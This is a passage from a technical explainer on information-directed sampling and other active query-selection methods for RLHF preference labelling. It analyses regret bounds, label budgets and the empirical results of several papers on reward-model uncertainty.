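The learner first uses least squares to fit a score function to the answers so far. This gives an estimated score s(x) for each response x, and a variance ψ(x, z) for the difference between the scores of any two responses x and z. This variance is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance. The printed formula squares the first two terms, apparently by mistake. The learner also computes a coefficient β such that, with high probability, every true difference lies within √(βψ) of its estimate.

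Each round then has six steps:

1. Take the response with the highest estimated score as the leader, L.
2. Find the most by which any response could plausibly beat the leader. This is δ, the largest value of s(z) − s(L) + √(βψ(L, z)) over all responses z.
3. Estimate the regret of every possible challenger x as Δ(x) = δ + s(L) − s(x).
4. Calculate the information from comparing each challenger with the leader, I(x) = log(1 + ψ(L, x)).
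5. Choose the challenger x and the probability p that together minimise ((1 − p)δ + pΔ(x))² / (p × I(x)).
6. With probability p, ask for a comparison of the leader and the challenger. Otherwise, show the leader twice and learn nothing.

For a given challenger, the best p is the smaller of 1 and δ / (s(L) − s(x)). The algorithm therefore always requests a comparison when the challenger's estimated score is within δ of the leader's. As evidence accumulates and δ shrinks, comparisons with clearly weaker responses become rare.

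Suppose the leader has an estimated score of 2, challenger X has 1.2 and challenger Y has 0.4. Let β be 4, and let the variances of the differences from the leader be 0.36 for X and 0.81 for Y. X could plausibly beat the leader by −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4, and Y by −1.6 + 1.8 = 0.2, so δ is 0.4.

| Challenger | Estimated regret | Information | Best p | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 4.16 |
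| Y | 2.0 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 4.31 |

A comparison with Y would provide almost twice as much information, but Y looks so much worse that X has a slightly lower ratio. The algorithm compares the leader with X half the time.

The information in step 4 is about the whole score function, so on its own it would have the weakness we saw with C and D. The algorithm avoids much of this weakness because one of the two responses is always the leader. Once A or B leads, the learner cannot ask raters to compare C with D.

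Fixing the leader also makes the search much faster. K responses form K² ordered pairs, counting each response paired with itself. The direct version of IDS compares every pair with every other pair, which takes on the order of K⁴ steps. Kirschner and Krause's version only goes through K challengers. That is 16 steps instead of 65,536 for 16 responses, and 100 instead of 100 million for 100 responses. These counts leave out the computation needed to refit the scores.

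### The regret bound for pairs

Kirschner and Krause's Theorem 1 limits the total regret of both responses over T rounds. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

√(T × β × (γ + log(1/ε)))

where γ is the total information gained and ε is the probability that the bound fails. If scores are linear in d features, this grows as d√T, apart from logarithmic factors. An ordinary linear bandit algorithm that sees rewards has the same rate.

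The main step of the proof shows that the information ratio never exceeds 12β:

1. Consider the response z with the highest upper limit, s(z) + √(βψ(L, z)). By the definition of δ, its estimated regret is exactly √(βψ), so its squared regret is βψ.
2. The algorithm assumes limits on the score function that keep ψ at 4 or below. In that range, log(1 + ψ) is at least ψ/3.
3. Always comparing z with the leader would therefore give a ratio of at most βψ / (ψ/3) = 3β. The algorithm picks the challenger and probability with the smallest ratio, so it does at least as well.
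4. The formula in step 5 of the algorithm leaves out the leader's own regret during a comparison. Including it at most doubles the regret, which multiplies the ratio by at most four and gives 12β.

A limit on the ratio then implies a limit on total regret, by the Cauchy-Schwarz argument behind Russo and Van Roy's bound. Kirschner and Krause prove a second bound for problems where a single best response leads the others by at least some margin. In the linear case, regret then grows only as d²(log T)² divided by the margin.

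Other algorithms have a lower regret rate when the number of options is finite. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) presents one whose regret grows as √(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and proves that no algorithm can improve on that. With 30 features, √(dT) is about a fifth of d√T. But if the option set can have any shape, d√T is the best possible rate.

The theorem assumes that the expected answer is proportional to the difference in scores, which limits how well it applies to human raters. For answers coded as 1 and −1, Kirschner and colleagues give the probability of picking the first response as (1 + its score − the other's score) / 2, so each extra point of difference raises the probability by the same amount. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first point raises it from 50% to 73%, but the third only from 88% to 95%. A least-squares fit to such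 answers would underestimate large differences relative to small ones, and the theorem doesn't cover this error. The linear approximation is reasonable only when all the scores are close together.

The algorithm must also be given limits on the size of the noise and the complexity of the score function. Kirschner and Krause tested it on numerical measurements with simulated noise and bias, so their experiments do not show how it would perform with raters' choices. In a later paper, *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause treat the choice of a pair as a game between a leader and a follower. They point out that the learner has to balance exploration and exploitation within each pair as well as from one round to the next.

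### Adding information to expected value

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies IDS to longer tasks. A policy (a rule for acting) takes H steps, and a rater compares two complete sequences of steps. A single response to a prompt is the case where H is 1. The learner has to discover the environment, which consists of the rewards and how each action changes the situation.

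Their algorithm replaces the ratio with a sum. In each episode it chooses the policy that maximises

expected value + (λ/2) × information gain

where λ sets the weight on information. IDS implicitly uses a weight too, but recalculates it every round. If Δ\* and g\* are the regret and information of the best mix, IDS will accept about Δ\*/(2g\*) of extra regret for one more bit. After two labels for A in the four-response example, that price is 11 points of regret per bit. Qi and colleagues keep λ fixed, and their formula for it requires knowing the number of episodes in advance.

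The chosen policy produces only one of the two sequences that the rater compares. The other comes from a fixed baseline policy and doesn't count towards regret. Fixing the baseline makes the choice simpler but can waste labels. If the baseline always produced C in the four-response example, the learner could never compare A with B. Its best comparison would provide 0.013 bits about the best response, roughly a twelfth of what comparing A with B would provide.

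#### The choice of target

Learning everything about a complex environment is wasteful, so Qi and colleagues divide the possible environments into K groups. Within each group, the best policy for any one environment has nearly the same value in all the other environments. The learner tries to find only the group that contains the true environment. They call this simplified target a surrogate environment.

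By that definition, the two possible orders of C and D could belong to the same group, because swapping them does not change the value of the best response. But Qi and colleagues group environments together only if every response has a similar reward in all of them. The two orders would therefore be in different groups, and the learner would again assign value to comparing C with D, even though that comparison cannot help it find the best response.

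#### The bounds and a gap in the proof

The stated bound on average regret over T episodes is

α√(T × H × log K) + Tε + T₀

where α measures how much rewards and future values can vary, and is at most H + 1. The tolerance ε says how similar the values within a group must be, and T₀ is a fixed number that does not depend on T. With S possible states and A possible actions, the bound grows as H²√(SAT), apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier IDS algorithm that observed rewards directly had a bound of H²√(S²A²T), which is ten times larger for ten states and ten actions. For single responses with d features, the new bound grows as √(dT), apart from a term for the number of groups.

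To see where the square root comes from, take any regret Δ, information gain g and weight λ. Since (Δ − λg)² cannot be negative,

Δ ≤ Δ²/(2λg) + λg/2

Summed over episodes, the first part is at most T/(2λ) times the largest information ratio, and the second is λ/2 times the total information. Pinsker's inequality helps bound the ratio. If the total information is at most log K, choosing λ to balance the two parts gives the square root in the bound.

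The proof does not establish that limit on total information. The algorithm's information gain includes what the learner would discover from the numerical rewards. The learner never sees those rewards, so this measure can count the same information repeatedly. Suppose the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which of A and B is better, and seeing their rewards would settle it. In the first round, the formula counts 1 bit. But the learner receives only a label, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty on average, so the formula counts another 0.84 bits in the second round. The total after two rounds is 1.84 bits, which exceeds the initial uncertainty.

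The proof fails where it equates this total with the information in a history that contains no rewards. Removing rewards from the information gain would fix that step, but the proof also relies on them there to limit the ratio. The bounds may still be true, but proving them requires a different argument.

Qi and colleagues also assume that the posterior converges on the true environment. Bradley-Terry labels alone cannot ensure this, because they depend only on differences between rewards. The learner must also try enough different actions for its posterior to converge, and an exploration rule is supposed to make it do so. The constant T₀ covers the episodes before the posterior is accurate enough, but the theorem does not give their number.

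#### The approximate version

Computing the groups is hard, so Qi and colleagues propose a second algorithm, Approximate-IDS, which uses the whole environment as its target. It also leaves the baseline's sequence and the rater's answer out of the information gain. This leaves a bonus for each action, which is larger when the learner is less sure of the action's reward and effect on the situation. A developer could add this bonus to the reward and train with standard methods such as proximal policy optimisation, which many RLHF systems already use.

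This is much more practical. Its stated bound is of the same order but relies on the same faulty step. However, the bonus no longer depends on how informative a comparison would be. With noisy rewards, C and D would get larger bonuses than A and B because their possible scores are further apart. Depending on λ, the algorithm might still choose A or B for their higher expected value.

Qi and colleagues suggest that their method could align language models with less human feedback, but they report no experiments, either on a language model or in a small simulation. They also do not test how sensitive the results are to λ, the baseline policy or the prior. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) test a different method of choosing which sequences to compare. Their algorithm collects pairs in batches, explores by randomising, and selects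 queries using optimal experimental design, a statistical method for picking informative measurements. In their experiments, it was competitive with learning from numerical rewards and needed few comparisons.

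## Does regret matter when the labelling budget is fixed?

IDS counts a loss every time it shows a poor response. Most labelling projects have no such loss, because a rater is paid the same to compare two bad answers as two good ones. If a developer buys 50,000 labels and releases the model only after collecting them all, the relevant measure is simple regret, which is how far the final choice falls short of the best one.

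### When testing comes before use

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, patients take the treatments under test, so each wrong choice harms someone and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream before it sells one, so only the quality of the cream it sells matters. An ordinary labelling project is like the cosmetics trial in that only the final result matters.

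Low cumulative regret does limit the expected regret of the final choice, known as simple regret, if the learner recommends each option with a probability equal to its share of the n rounds. The expected simple regret is then the cumulative regret divided by n, so a cumulative regret of 100 over 1,000 rounds gives an expected simple regret of 0.1.

But Bubeck and colleagues prove that very low cumulative regret also limits how good the final choice can be. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that its total regret grows no faster than some function ε(n). Then for some ordering of the options, its simple regret is at least

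(Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the problem. The smaller ε(n) is, the higher this floor. For options that either win or lose, the idea of the proof is:

1. To keep its regret low, the algorithm must try bad options rarely, on the order of ε(n) times.
2. The best option may happen to lose every time the algorithm tries it. It then looks like a bad option, so the algorithm tries it just as rarely.
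3. The chance of such a losing streak shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. With few tries, it remains fairly large.

Over n rounds, good algorithms for cumulative regret try each bad option about ln n times. If the best option wins three times in four, the chance that it loses ln n times in a row is (1/4)^(ln n), or about n^(−1.39). Doubling the number of rounds cuts this chance by 62%. If the learner gives every option an equal share of the rounds, doubling the rounds squares the chance that the best option loses every time, so 1% becomes 0.01%.

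In the long run, plain equal sampling makes better final choices than an upper-confidence rule, though this advantage may take very many rounds to appear. Bubeck and colleagues also show, in theory and in simulations, that algorithms with low cumulative regret can make better final choices when the number of rounds is small or moderate. Labelling projects buy few labels per prompt, so the long-run result is a reason to doubt the objective of IDS, but it doesn't justify choosing pairs at random.

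Some algorithms target simple regret directly. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* describes Successive Rejects, which samples the remaining options equally and drops the worst after each phase. With K options and n samples, its simple regret falls as e^(−cn/(H ln K)), where c is a constant and H is the sum of 1/gap² over all the options except the best. For gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, H is 100 + 25 + 4 = 129, so the closest rival contributes more than three quarters of H. Successive Rejects also takes most of its samples from good options, but only because they are hard to tell apart.

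### What the regret term does to the choice of pair

Because it counts regret, pairwise IDS may "query" a response against itself. In the earlier example with four responses, it does this in 69% of rounds after two labels in favour of A. A developer can skip those rounds without using any of the labelling budget, but they have no benefit either, because IDS still requests the same comparison of A with B, about two rounds later on average.

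A more serious problem is that the regret term can make IDS choose a less informative pair. Suppose a learner doesn't know whether raters enjoy humour and thinks both possibilities equally likely. There are three candidate responses to a prompt:

| Response | Score if raters enjoy humour | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 |
| One joke | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Full of jokes | 1 | −1 |

The best response is either the plain one or the one with a single joke. Comparing those two has a regret of 0.2, but their scores are so close that a label provides only 0.007 bits about which response is best. Comparing the plain response with the one full of jokes has a regret of 2.2. The plain response wins 73% of the time if raters enjoy humour and 95% if they don't, so the label provides 0.072 bits.

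The information ratios are 5.6 and 67, and IDS always compares the two good responses. A developer who pays by the label would strongly prefer the other comparison, which provides ten times as much information for the same price. The example depends on responses sharing a feature, so that a label about a bad response also provides information about good ones. Reward models routinely rely on this kind of generalisation.

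### Reasons to keep it

Poor responses do matter when a chatbot shows two answers to a member of the public and asks which is better. The user is relying on the answers while testing them, like a patient in a medical trial. Comparing a response with itself also makes sense here, since showing the same response twice amounts to answering the user without asking anything. Even in this setting, strong regret may be too strict a measure, because a user who sees one good answer and one bad one can use the good one.

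Violent or abusive responses can also harm the raters who read them, so a developer might want to limit how many raters see. These responses should have low scores, but a dull wrong answer may score just as low without hurting the rater. It would be better to exclude harmful text or penalise it separately than to penalise every low score.

The best argument for keeping regret in a labelling project is that it steers queries towards responses the finished model might give. In the earlier example of Kirschner and Krause's algorithm, challenger Y offered more information about the scores, but the algorithm chose X because of its lower regret. Without the regret term, it would have chosen Y, which was less likely to be better than the leader. X has a 9% chance of being better and Y only 4%, if the score differences follow normal distributions with the means and variances in that example.

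However, regret helps there only because the algorithm measures information about the whole score function. If it measured information about which response is best, it would need the correction much less. When the developer can choose a good target for the information, regret is unnecessary and, as the humour example shows, can make the results worse.

### A problem where every question costs 1

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study a case in which regret clearly belongs, because the learner asks questions while it is already at work. In each round, it either takes one of N actions or asks a person about one of them. An action has outcome 1 with probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise, and the person's preference for outcome 1 is a number θ between 0 and 1. The expected reward is

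φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ)

so it is high when the likely outcome is the one the person wants. The learner knows neither φ nor θ at the start, and it sees outcomes but never rewards. Each question costs 1, which is the most that any action can earn.

Thompson sampling never selects a question, because a question has a reward of −1 and so cannot be the best action. Without answers, the average of θ stays at 1/2 for every other action, so each of those actions has an expected reward of 1/2. The learner never finds out which action the person prefers, however many outcomes it observes, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

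Asking at fixed intervals also leads to linear regret, because each question adds regret and the questions never stop. "Explore then exploit", which gathers information for a set number of rounds and then always takes the action that looks best, has linear regret too. There is some chance that it settles on the wrong action, in which case it adds regret in every later round. Jeon and Van Roy argue that current practice follows this pattern, since developers collect feedback first and then deploy the model.

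They prove that the regret of IDS over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. IDS asks a question when the answer is worth the regret it adds, and asks less often as uncertainty shrinks. In simulations with sixteen actions, averaged over ten random problems, explore-then-exploit often failed to find the best action even after trying each action and question 100 or 500 times. The regret of IDS grew roughly as √T, which they conjecture is the true rate.

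This is good evidence against Thompson sampling when questions have a cost, but weaker evidence against a fixed labelling budget. In explore-then-exploit, regret after deployment is the simple regret of the final choice multiplied by the number of rounds in use. By definition, it grows linearly however small the simple regret is, and a larger budget lowers the slope by reducing the simple regret.

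The linear result also assumes that the exploration phase stays the same length however long the model will be in use. Suppose the developer tries each action and question m times, which leaves an error of about 1/√m in each estimate. Ignoring constants, total regret over T rounds is then roughly m + T/√m. Setting m to T^(2/3) makes both terms T^(2/3), which grows more slowly than the T^(3/4) bound proved for IDS. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 31,600.

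The constants in the IDS bound are also large. With sixteen actions and sixteen questions, the bound is √(33 ln(4T)) × 32^(3/4) × T^(3/4). Regret can never exceed 2 per round, and the bound improves on that limit only after about a billion rounds. The simulation results are more encouraging. The practical lesson for developers is to match the labelling budget to the expected use of the model and, if possible, to keep asking some questions after release.

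### Choosing queries for the final policy

If regret is only a rough guide to which queries matter, a rule could instead measure directly what a label would reveal about the final choice. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, propose such a rule, known as IDRL. Despite the similar name, it has no regret term. For each query it:

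1. Draws several reward functions from the posterior and finds the best policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Picks the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Asks the question that provides the most information about that difference.

In one illustration, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. There is a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn nearby, but the robot can make only four moves. Only two routes could be best, and both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. That takes two questions instead of four.

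Lindner and colleagues considered measuring information about which policy is best, as Russo and Van Roy's version of IDS does. They rejected this partly because it is hard to compute and partly because it treats all uncertainty about the best policy alike. If two policies are almost equally good, finding out which is better hardly improves the final choice. Measuring the difference in reward accounts for how much the choice matters.

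IDRL would handle both examples above correctly. In the four-response example, only A and B can be candidates, so it would compare A with B and ignore C and D. In the humour example, the candidates are the plain response and the one with a single joke, but IDRL can choose any pair for raters to compare. It would choose a comparison that includes the response full of jokes, because that label reveals most about the difference between the candidates.

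In one experiment, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner could ask for ratings of 20 short clips. The table shows the regret of the policy it then learned.

| Query rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
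| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries to maximise information about the whole reward function did slightly worse than choosing them at random. IDRL did far better than both, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL concentrated its queries on the parts of the corridor that the current policies reached.

Results with comparisons, all answered by a simulator, are less one-sided. In a driving simulator, IDRL was only a little better than plain information gain. On eight standard robot tasks, with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned good policies faster on average. It clearly did best on some tasks, such as Hopper, but did worse than random queries on a few, such as HalfCheetah.

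IDRL also needs a lot of computation, because it has to train the candidate policies. The corridor experiment took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler rules, and the eight tasks took four times as long as with other methods. For a language model, each candidate policy would be another model to train, unless a method that needs less computation, such as picking the top-scoring response from a fixed list, is good enough. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained for one environment may not generalise well to others, which matters for a language model that will be given new prompts.

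Li and Yan apply a similar idea to RLHF itself. The optimistic methods they criticise favour responses that might be much better than a fixed reference. In their example, one response has a score of 1, two others have a score of 0, and the reference is mostly the good response. Because it is uncertain how the two poor responses compare with the good one, the learner favours both of them. Raters then compare the two poor responses with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one.

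The learner's policy can have at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 short of the best one for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the range of possible scores and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If R/β is 20, that is more than 240 million rounds.

Comparing each new response with one from the reference solves this problem, but if the reference usually gives a terrible answer, the new response almost always wins and the learner cannot identify the best new response. Qi and colleagues' fixed baseline policy has the same weakness.

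Li and Yan therefore update the reference every round. They compare a response from the current model with one from the previous round's model, and look for responses whose advantage over the latest model is uncertain. They prove that regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), apart from factors that depend on the number of responses, the score range and how well the original model matches human preferences. When β is 0.02, this is almost √T. Regret here means the total shortfall of the models produced in each round, so dividing it by T gives their average shortfall. A developer could release any one of these models. The proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and the method has not been tested experimentally.

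### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, have a different goal: to correctly predict the better response in every pair. They argue that common methods waste labels by choosing the pair whose score difference has the widest confidence interval. If the interval runs from 1 to 5, it's already clear which response is better. An interval from −0.3 to 0.7 is much narrower but includes zero, so either response could still be better.

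Their simpler algorithm picks the pair with the largest value of

half the width of the interval − |estimated difference|

For the two intervals above, this gives 2 − 3 = −1 and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rule selects the second pair. It favours near-ties, but only while the learner's estimates for them are still uncertain.

The reduction in labels can be large. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small score difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. A method that looks only at interval widths spreads its labels almost evenly, so it keeps collecting labels for easy pairs until it has resolved the hard one. It needs on the order of d/ε² labels, whereas Zhao and Jun's method needs d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, this is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants.

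The other algorithm plans whole batches of queries and has a more general guarantee. The number of labels it needs depends on how hard the particular problem is, and the main term is close to a lower bound for any method, provided that score differences aren't too large. But the confidence interval behind the guarantee is valid only if earlier answers don't influence which pairs the learner asks about. The algorithm therefore ends by collecting a second label for every query it has made, which doubles the number of labels.

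Near-ties matter much less for simple regret. In the example with 100 pairs, half of the 200 labels go to a single pair in which the wrong choice would add only 0.1 to the regret. Zhao and Jun reply that finding the best response is too narrow a goal, because a reward model that identifies the winner may still misrank second and third place. This is fair for RLHF, where training uses the scores of many responses and not just the top one. Still, misranking two nearly equal responses does little damage to training either. Some methods do the opposite and select pairs with large quality gaps.

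Zhao and Jun tested their simpler algorithm on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. It predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods, including random choice. They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, which is close to a test of simple regret. Two larger reward models, used as judges, both preferred the simpler algorithm's picks on average at all three budgets, though some differences were within the margin of error.

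Choosing near-ties without regard to uncertainty can give poor results. In a simulation with 100 pairs, 40 were close, and all 40 depended on the same feature. A rule that always selected the closest pair used its labels on that feature and left many of the easy pairs uncertain. It did much worse than every other method, including random choice.

*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) combines a preference for near-ties with an explicit goal of low simple regret. The task is to find the best of several language models for each type of prompt, using a fixed number of comparisons. The method chooses two different models to compare with a probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that one beats the other. An even match therefore gets 2.8 times the weight of a 90/10 match.

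In simulations with 1,000 labels, this rule often did much better than random choice. A version of Thompson sampling for duels and two rules based on informativeness sometimes did worse than random choice, which fits Bubeck and colleagues' warning. Results on real comparisons varied. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, the ranking learned with this rule agreed with almost 80% of judgements after 100 labels, while the ranking learned with random choice was barely better than guessing. That is a surprisingly big gain from such a mild preference, so the experiment needs repeating. On a newer dataset with five strong models, the rule did no better than random choice.

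The rule also ignores how good the two models are, so two evenly matched terrible models get the same weight as two evenly matched excellent ones. Roy and colleagues suggest dropping clearly inferior models as a future improvement, which would restore some of the effect of the regret term in IDS.

### How far a budget goes

Information theory sets a minimum number of labels that any of these rules would need. If sixteen responses are equally likely to be best, the learner starts with log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. A label comparing two responses whose scores differ by 1 provides at most 0.16 bits, so finding the best response takes at least 4 / 0.16 = 25 labels on average. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error, up to 0.48 bits of uncertainty can remain, and the minimum falls to 22 labels.

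The real number is usually much higher. Suppose one response has a score of 1 and the other fifteen have a score of 0. A random pair includes the best response only one time in eight. Otherwise the pair is evenly matched, and the label gives no information about which response is best. The first label therefore provides an average of 0.16 / 8 = 0.02 bits. Larger score differences help, but even if raters never made mistakes, each of the other fifteen responses would have to lose at least once, which takes fifteen comparisons.

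At 25 labels per prompt, a budget of 50,000 labels covers 2,000 prompts, and at Lambert's prices each prompt costs between $25 and $250. Developers don't buy that many labels per prompt. Asghari and colleagues buy one, which removes at most 4% of the uncertainty about the best of sixteen responses if the scores differ by 1. Nearly all the value of that label must come from improving the reward model's predictions for other prompts. A rule that chooses comparisons only to find the best response to the current prompt leaves out most of that value, with or without a regret term.

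## Does the method save labels when training language models?

Asghari and colleagues collect only one label per prompt but still report a large saving. Their algorithm, information-directed exploration, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard RLHF system trained on 200,000. But the two systems differed in more than how they chose response pairs, and a computer program supplied every label. Other teams have found smaller savings or none.

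### Uncertainty from 100 small networks

The system builds on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model. With its output layer removed, the model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. A much smaller network, the head, turns the embedding into a score. Asghari and colleagues supplement the ordinary head with an ensemble of 100 others. Each head in the ensemble adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from every label.

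The frozen networks keep the ensemble's members from making the same predictions everywhere. All 100 members are trained on the same labels, so for familiar kinds of response, each learning network comes to cancel the random output of its frozen partner, and the members' predictions agree. For unfamiliar responses, training has not corrected the random output, so the predictions differ.

A model of this kind is an epistemic neural network. It takes as input the prompt, the response and an epistemic index, which here is the number that identifies the ensemble member. The extra networks add well under 5% to the parameter count because they all share one embedding.

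For each of the 120 possible pairs among a prompt's sixteen responses, each of the 100 ensemble members estimates the probability that the first response will win. The rater sees the pair for which these estimates vary most. If half the members give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If all of them give 0.5, the variance is zero, even though they predict that either response is equally likely to win. A high variance guarantees that the rater's choice will provide a lot of information about the scores, by the Pinsker argument given earlier.

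This rule is not IDS as Russo and Van Roy defined it, because it has no explicit regret term and it measures information about scores rather than about which response is best. In the earlier example with four responses, it would therefore choose the two worst, C and D. The system has some protection against this because the latest version of the language model generates all the candidates, so responses like C and D should become rare as the model improves.

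Some of the rule's early success may come from picking dissimilar responses rather than from measuring uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues picked their example pairs, including "positive" and "Neutral.", with an ensemble that had not yet seen any labels. At that stage, the members differ only in their random weights, so a high variance mostly means that the two responses' embeddings are far apart. A rule that picked the two least similar responses might do nearly as well at first, but Asghari and colleagues do not report testing one.

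### What the tenfold saving compares

Asghari and colleagues compare four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial model throughout | Random |
| Periodic | A model retrained every 400 batches | Random |
| Online | The latest model | Two at random from sixteen |
| Information-directed | The latest model | Highest variance among sixteen |

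Each trained model answered 1,000 new prompts. A simulated rater gave the probability that it would prefer each answer to the initial model's, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The offline algorithm needed more than 200,000 labels to reach the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with 20,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier methods had reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

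The tenfold figure includes the gain from fresher responses, and the online algorithm's results are the best evidence of how large that gain is. Asghari and colleagues plot its win rate alongside the others and report that it does much better than the offline algorithm, so selection alone must save less than a factor of ten at this point, though they do not state how much less. The periodic algorithm can't be used to estimate the gain at 20,000 labels because it is the same as the offline algorithm until it first retrains, after 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels.

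Even the comparison with the online algorithm does not fully isolate the effect of the labels. For each labelled prompt, the online algorithm trains the language model on the pair of responses that the rater saw and on the pair with the highest and lowest estimated scores. If the information-directed version does the same, as its description implies, choosing a different pair for the rater also changes the text that the language model learns from. Some of the gain could come from that text rather than from the label.

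Making online updating work was itself an achievement, because earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. In the standard update, the training signal for a response is p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that it beats the other response in the pair. If p is 0.7, the two responses get signals of 0.2 and −0.2, which sum to zero. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. With a nudge of 0.05, the signals would be 0.25 and −0.15, so on balance the model becomes slightly more likely to give responses like the ones it sampled. The nudge prevented the collapse without slowing training. Both online versions use it, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

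### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels chosen by their algorithm would match one billion used offline. This is an extrapolation. They had 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the data. For each algorithm they fit

win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and b controls how quickly it rises from there.

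If both curves keep this shape, the number of offline labels needed to match n well-chosen ones grows as n raised to the ratio of the two values of b. When the well-chosen labels increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million, the offline labels have to increase 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to one billion. The ratio must therefore be about ln 5,000 / ln 50, or 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at one million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold, so a modest error in the fit greatly changes the projected gain.

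The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In the earlier DeepMind experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, every algorithm's win rate appeared to level off, which they attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If either curve levels off in the new system, the projection will be wrong.

### A rater that makes only random errors

The simulated rater is based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google language model, and Google trained it on real human feedback. Its labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so all its errors are random noise. The learner's reward model uses the same formula, so its assumption about how errors arise is correct.

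The label noise was probably substantial. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator, two draws for the same query gave the same label about 62% of the time. If all queries were equally hard, the simulated rater would pick the better response 74% of the time, much like a real rater facing a score difference of 1. The experiments are good evidence that selection can work with noisy labels, but they cannot show the effect of shared bias, because the same simulator supplies the labels and judges the final models.

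### How good the uncertainty estimates are

How well a variance rule works depends on the ensemble used to estimate the variance. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested a similar rule on stored human comparisons between two summaries of the same Reddit post and found no benefit. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 of these comparisons at random, chose one, and revealed its label. It did this for 4,096 labels, using a reward model with 417 million parameters.

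None of the three rules tested for choosing comparisons was significantly more accurate than random choice over five runs. One rule picked the comparison with the highest variance across the ensemble, one used Thompson sampling, and one picked the comparison for which a single prediction was closest to 50/50.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full set of human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then checked whether an ensemble trained on less data disagreed most where its predictions were worst. In their best case, the rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, where 1 would be perfect. Disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too similar, because each began as a copy of the same pretrained model.

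Sharing can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind ensembles share even more, with all their members using the same embedding. But they have stronger ways of keeping their members different. Asghari and colleagues use frozen random networks, and Dwaracherla and colleagues penalise each member for moving away from its own random starting point. Gleave and Irving relied on a random final layer and on random weighting of the data, in which each member counted a given label either twice or not at all.

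Dwaracherla and colleagues tested their ensemble of ten networks by having it predict two labels jointly. This is a better test than predicting one label because two models can give the same prediction for one label but different predictions for a pair. Suppose that, given the data so far, raters are equally likely to be people who choose response A 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Then A has a 50% chance of winning the first label, but two labels have an 82% chance of agreeing (0.9² + 0.1²). An ordinary reward model that predicts 50% treats the labels as independent, which gives them only a 50% chance of agreeing. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble and an ordinary reward model were about equally good at predicting single labels, but the ensemble was much better at predicting pairs.

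In one example, the simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. The algorithm that used the ensemble sometimes favored the wrong response, but its range of plausible probabilities always extended above 50%, so it kept exploring and eventually corrected the mistake. A version with a single reward model made the same kind of mistake and never corrected it.

There may also have been little to gain in Gleave and Irving's task. Even after training on all of the roughly 93,000 labels, their reward model agreed with raters on only 62% of test comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Their algorithm could also choose only among existing comparisons, and they acknowledge that building new pairs might have produced more informative ones.

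### Informative labels and useful training examples

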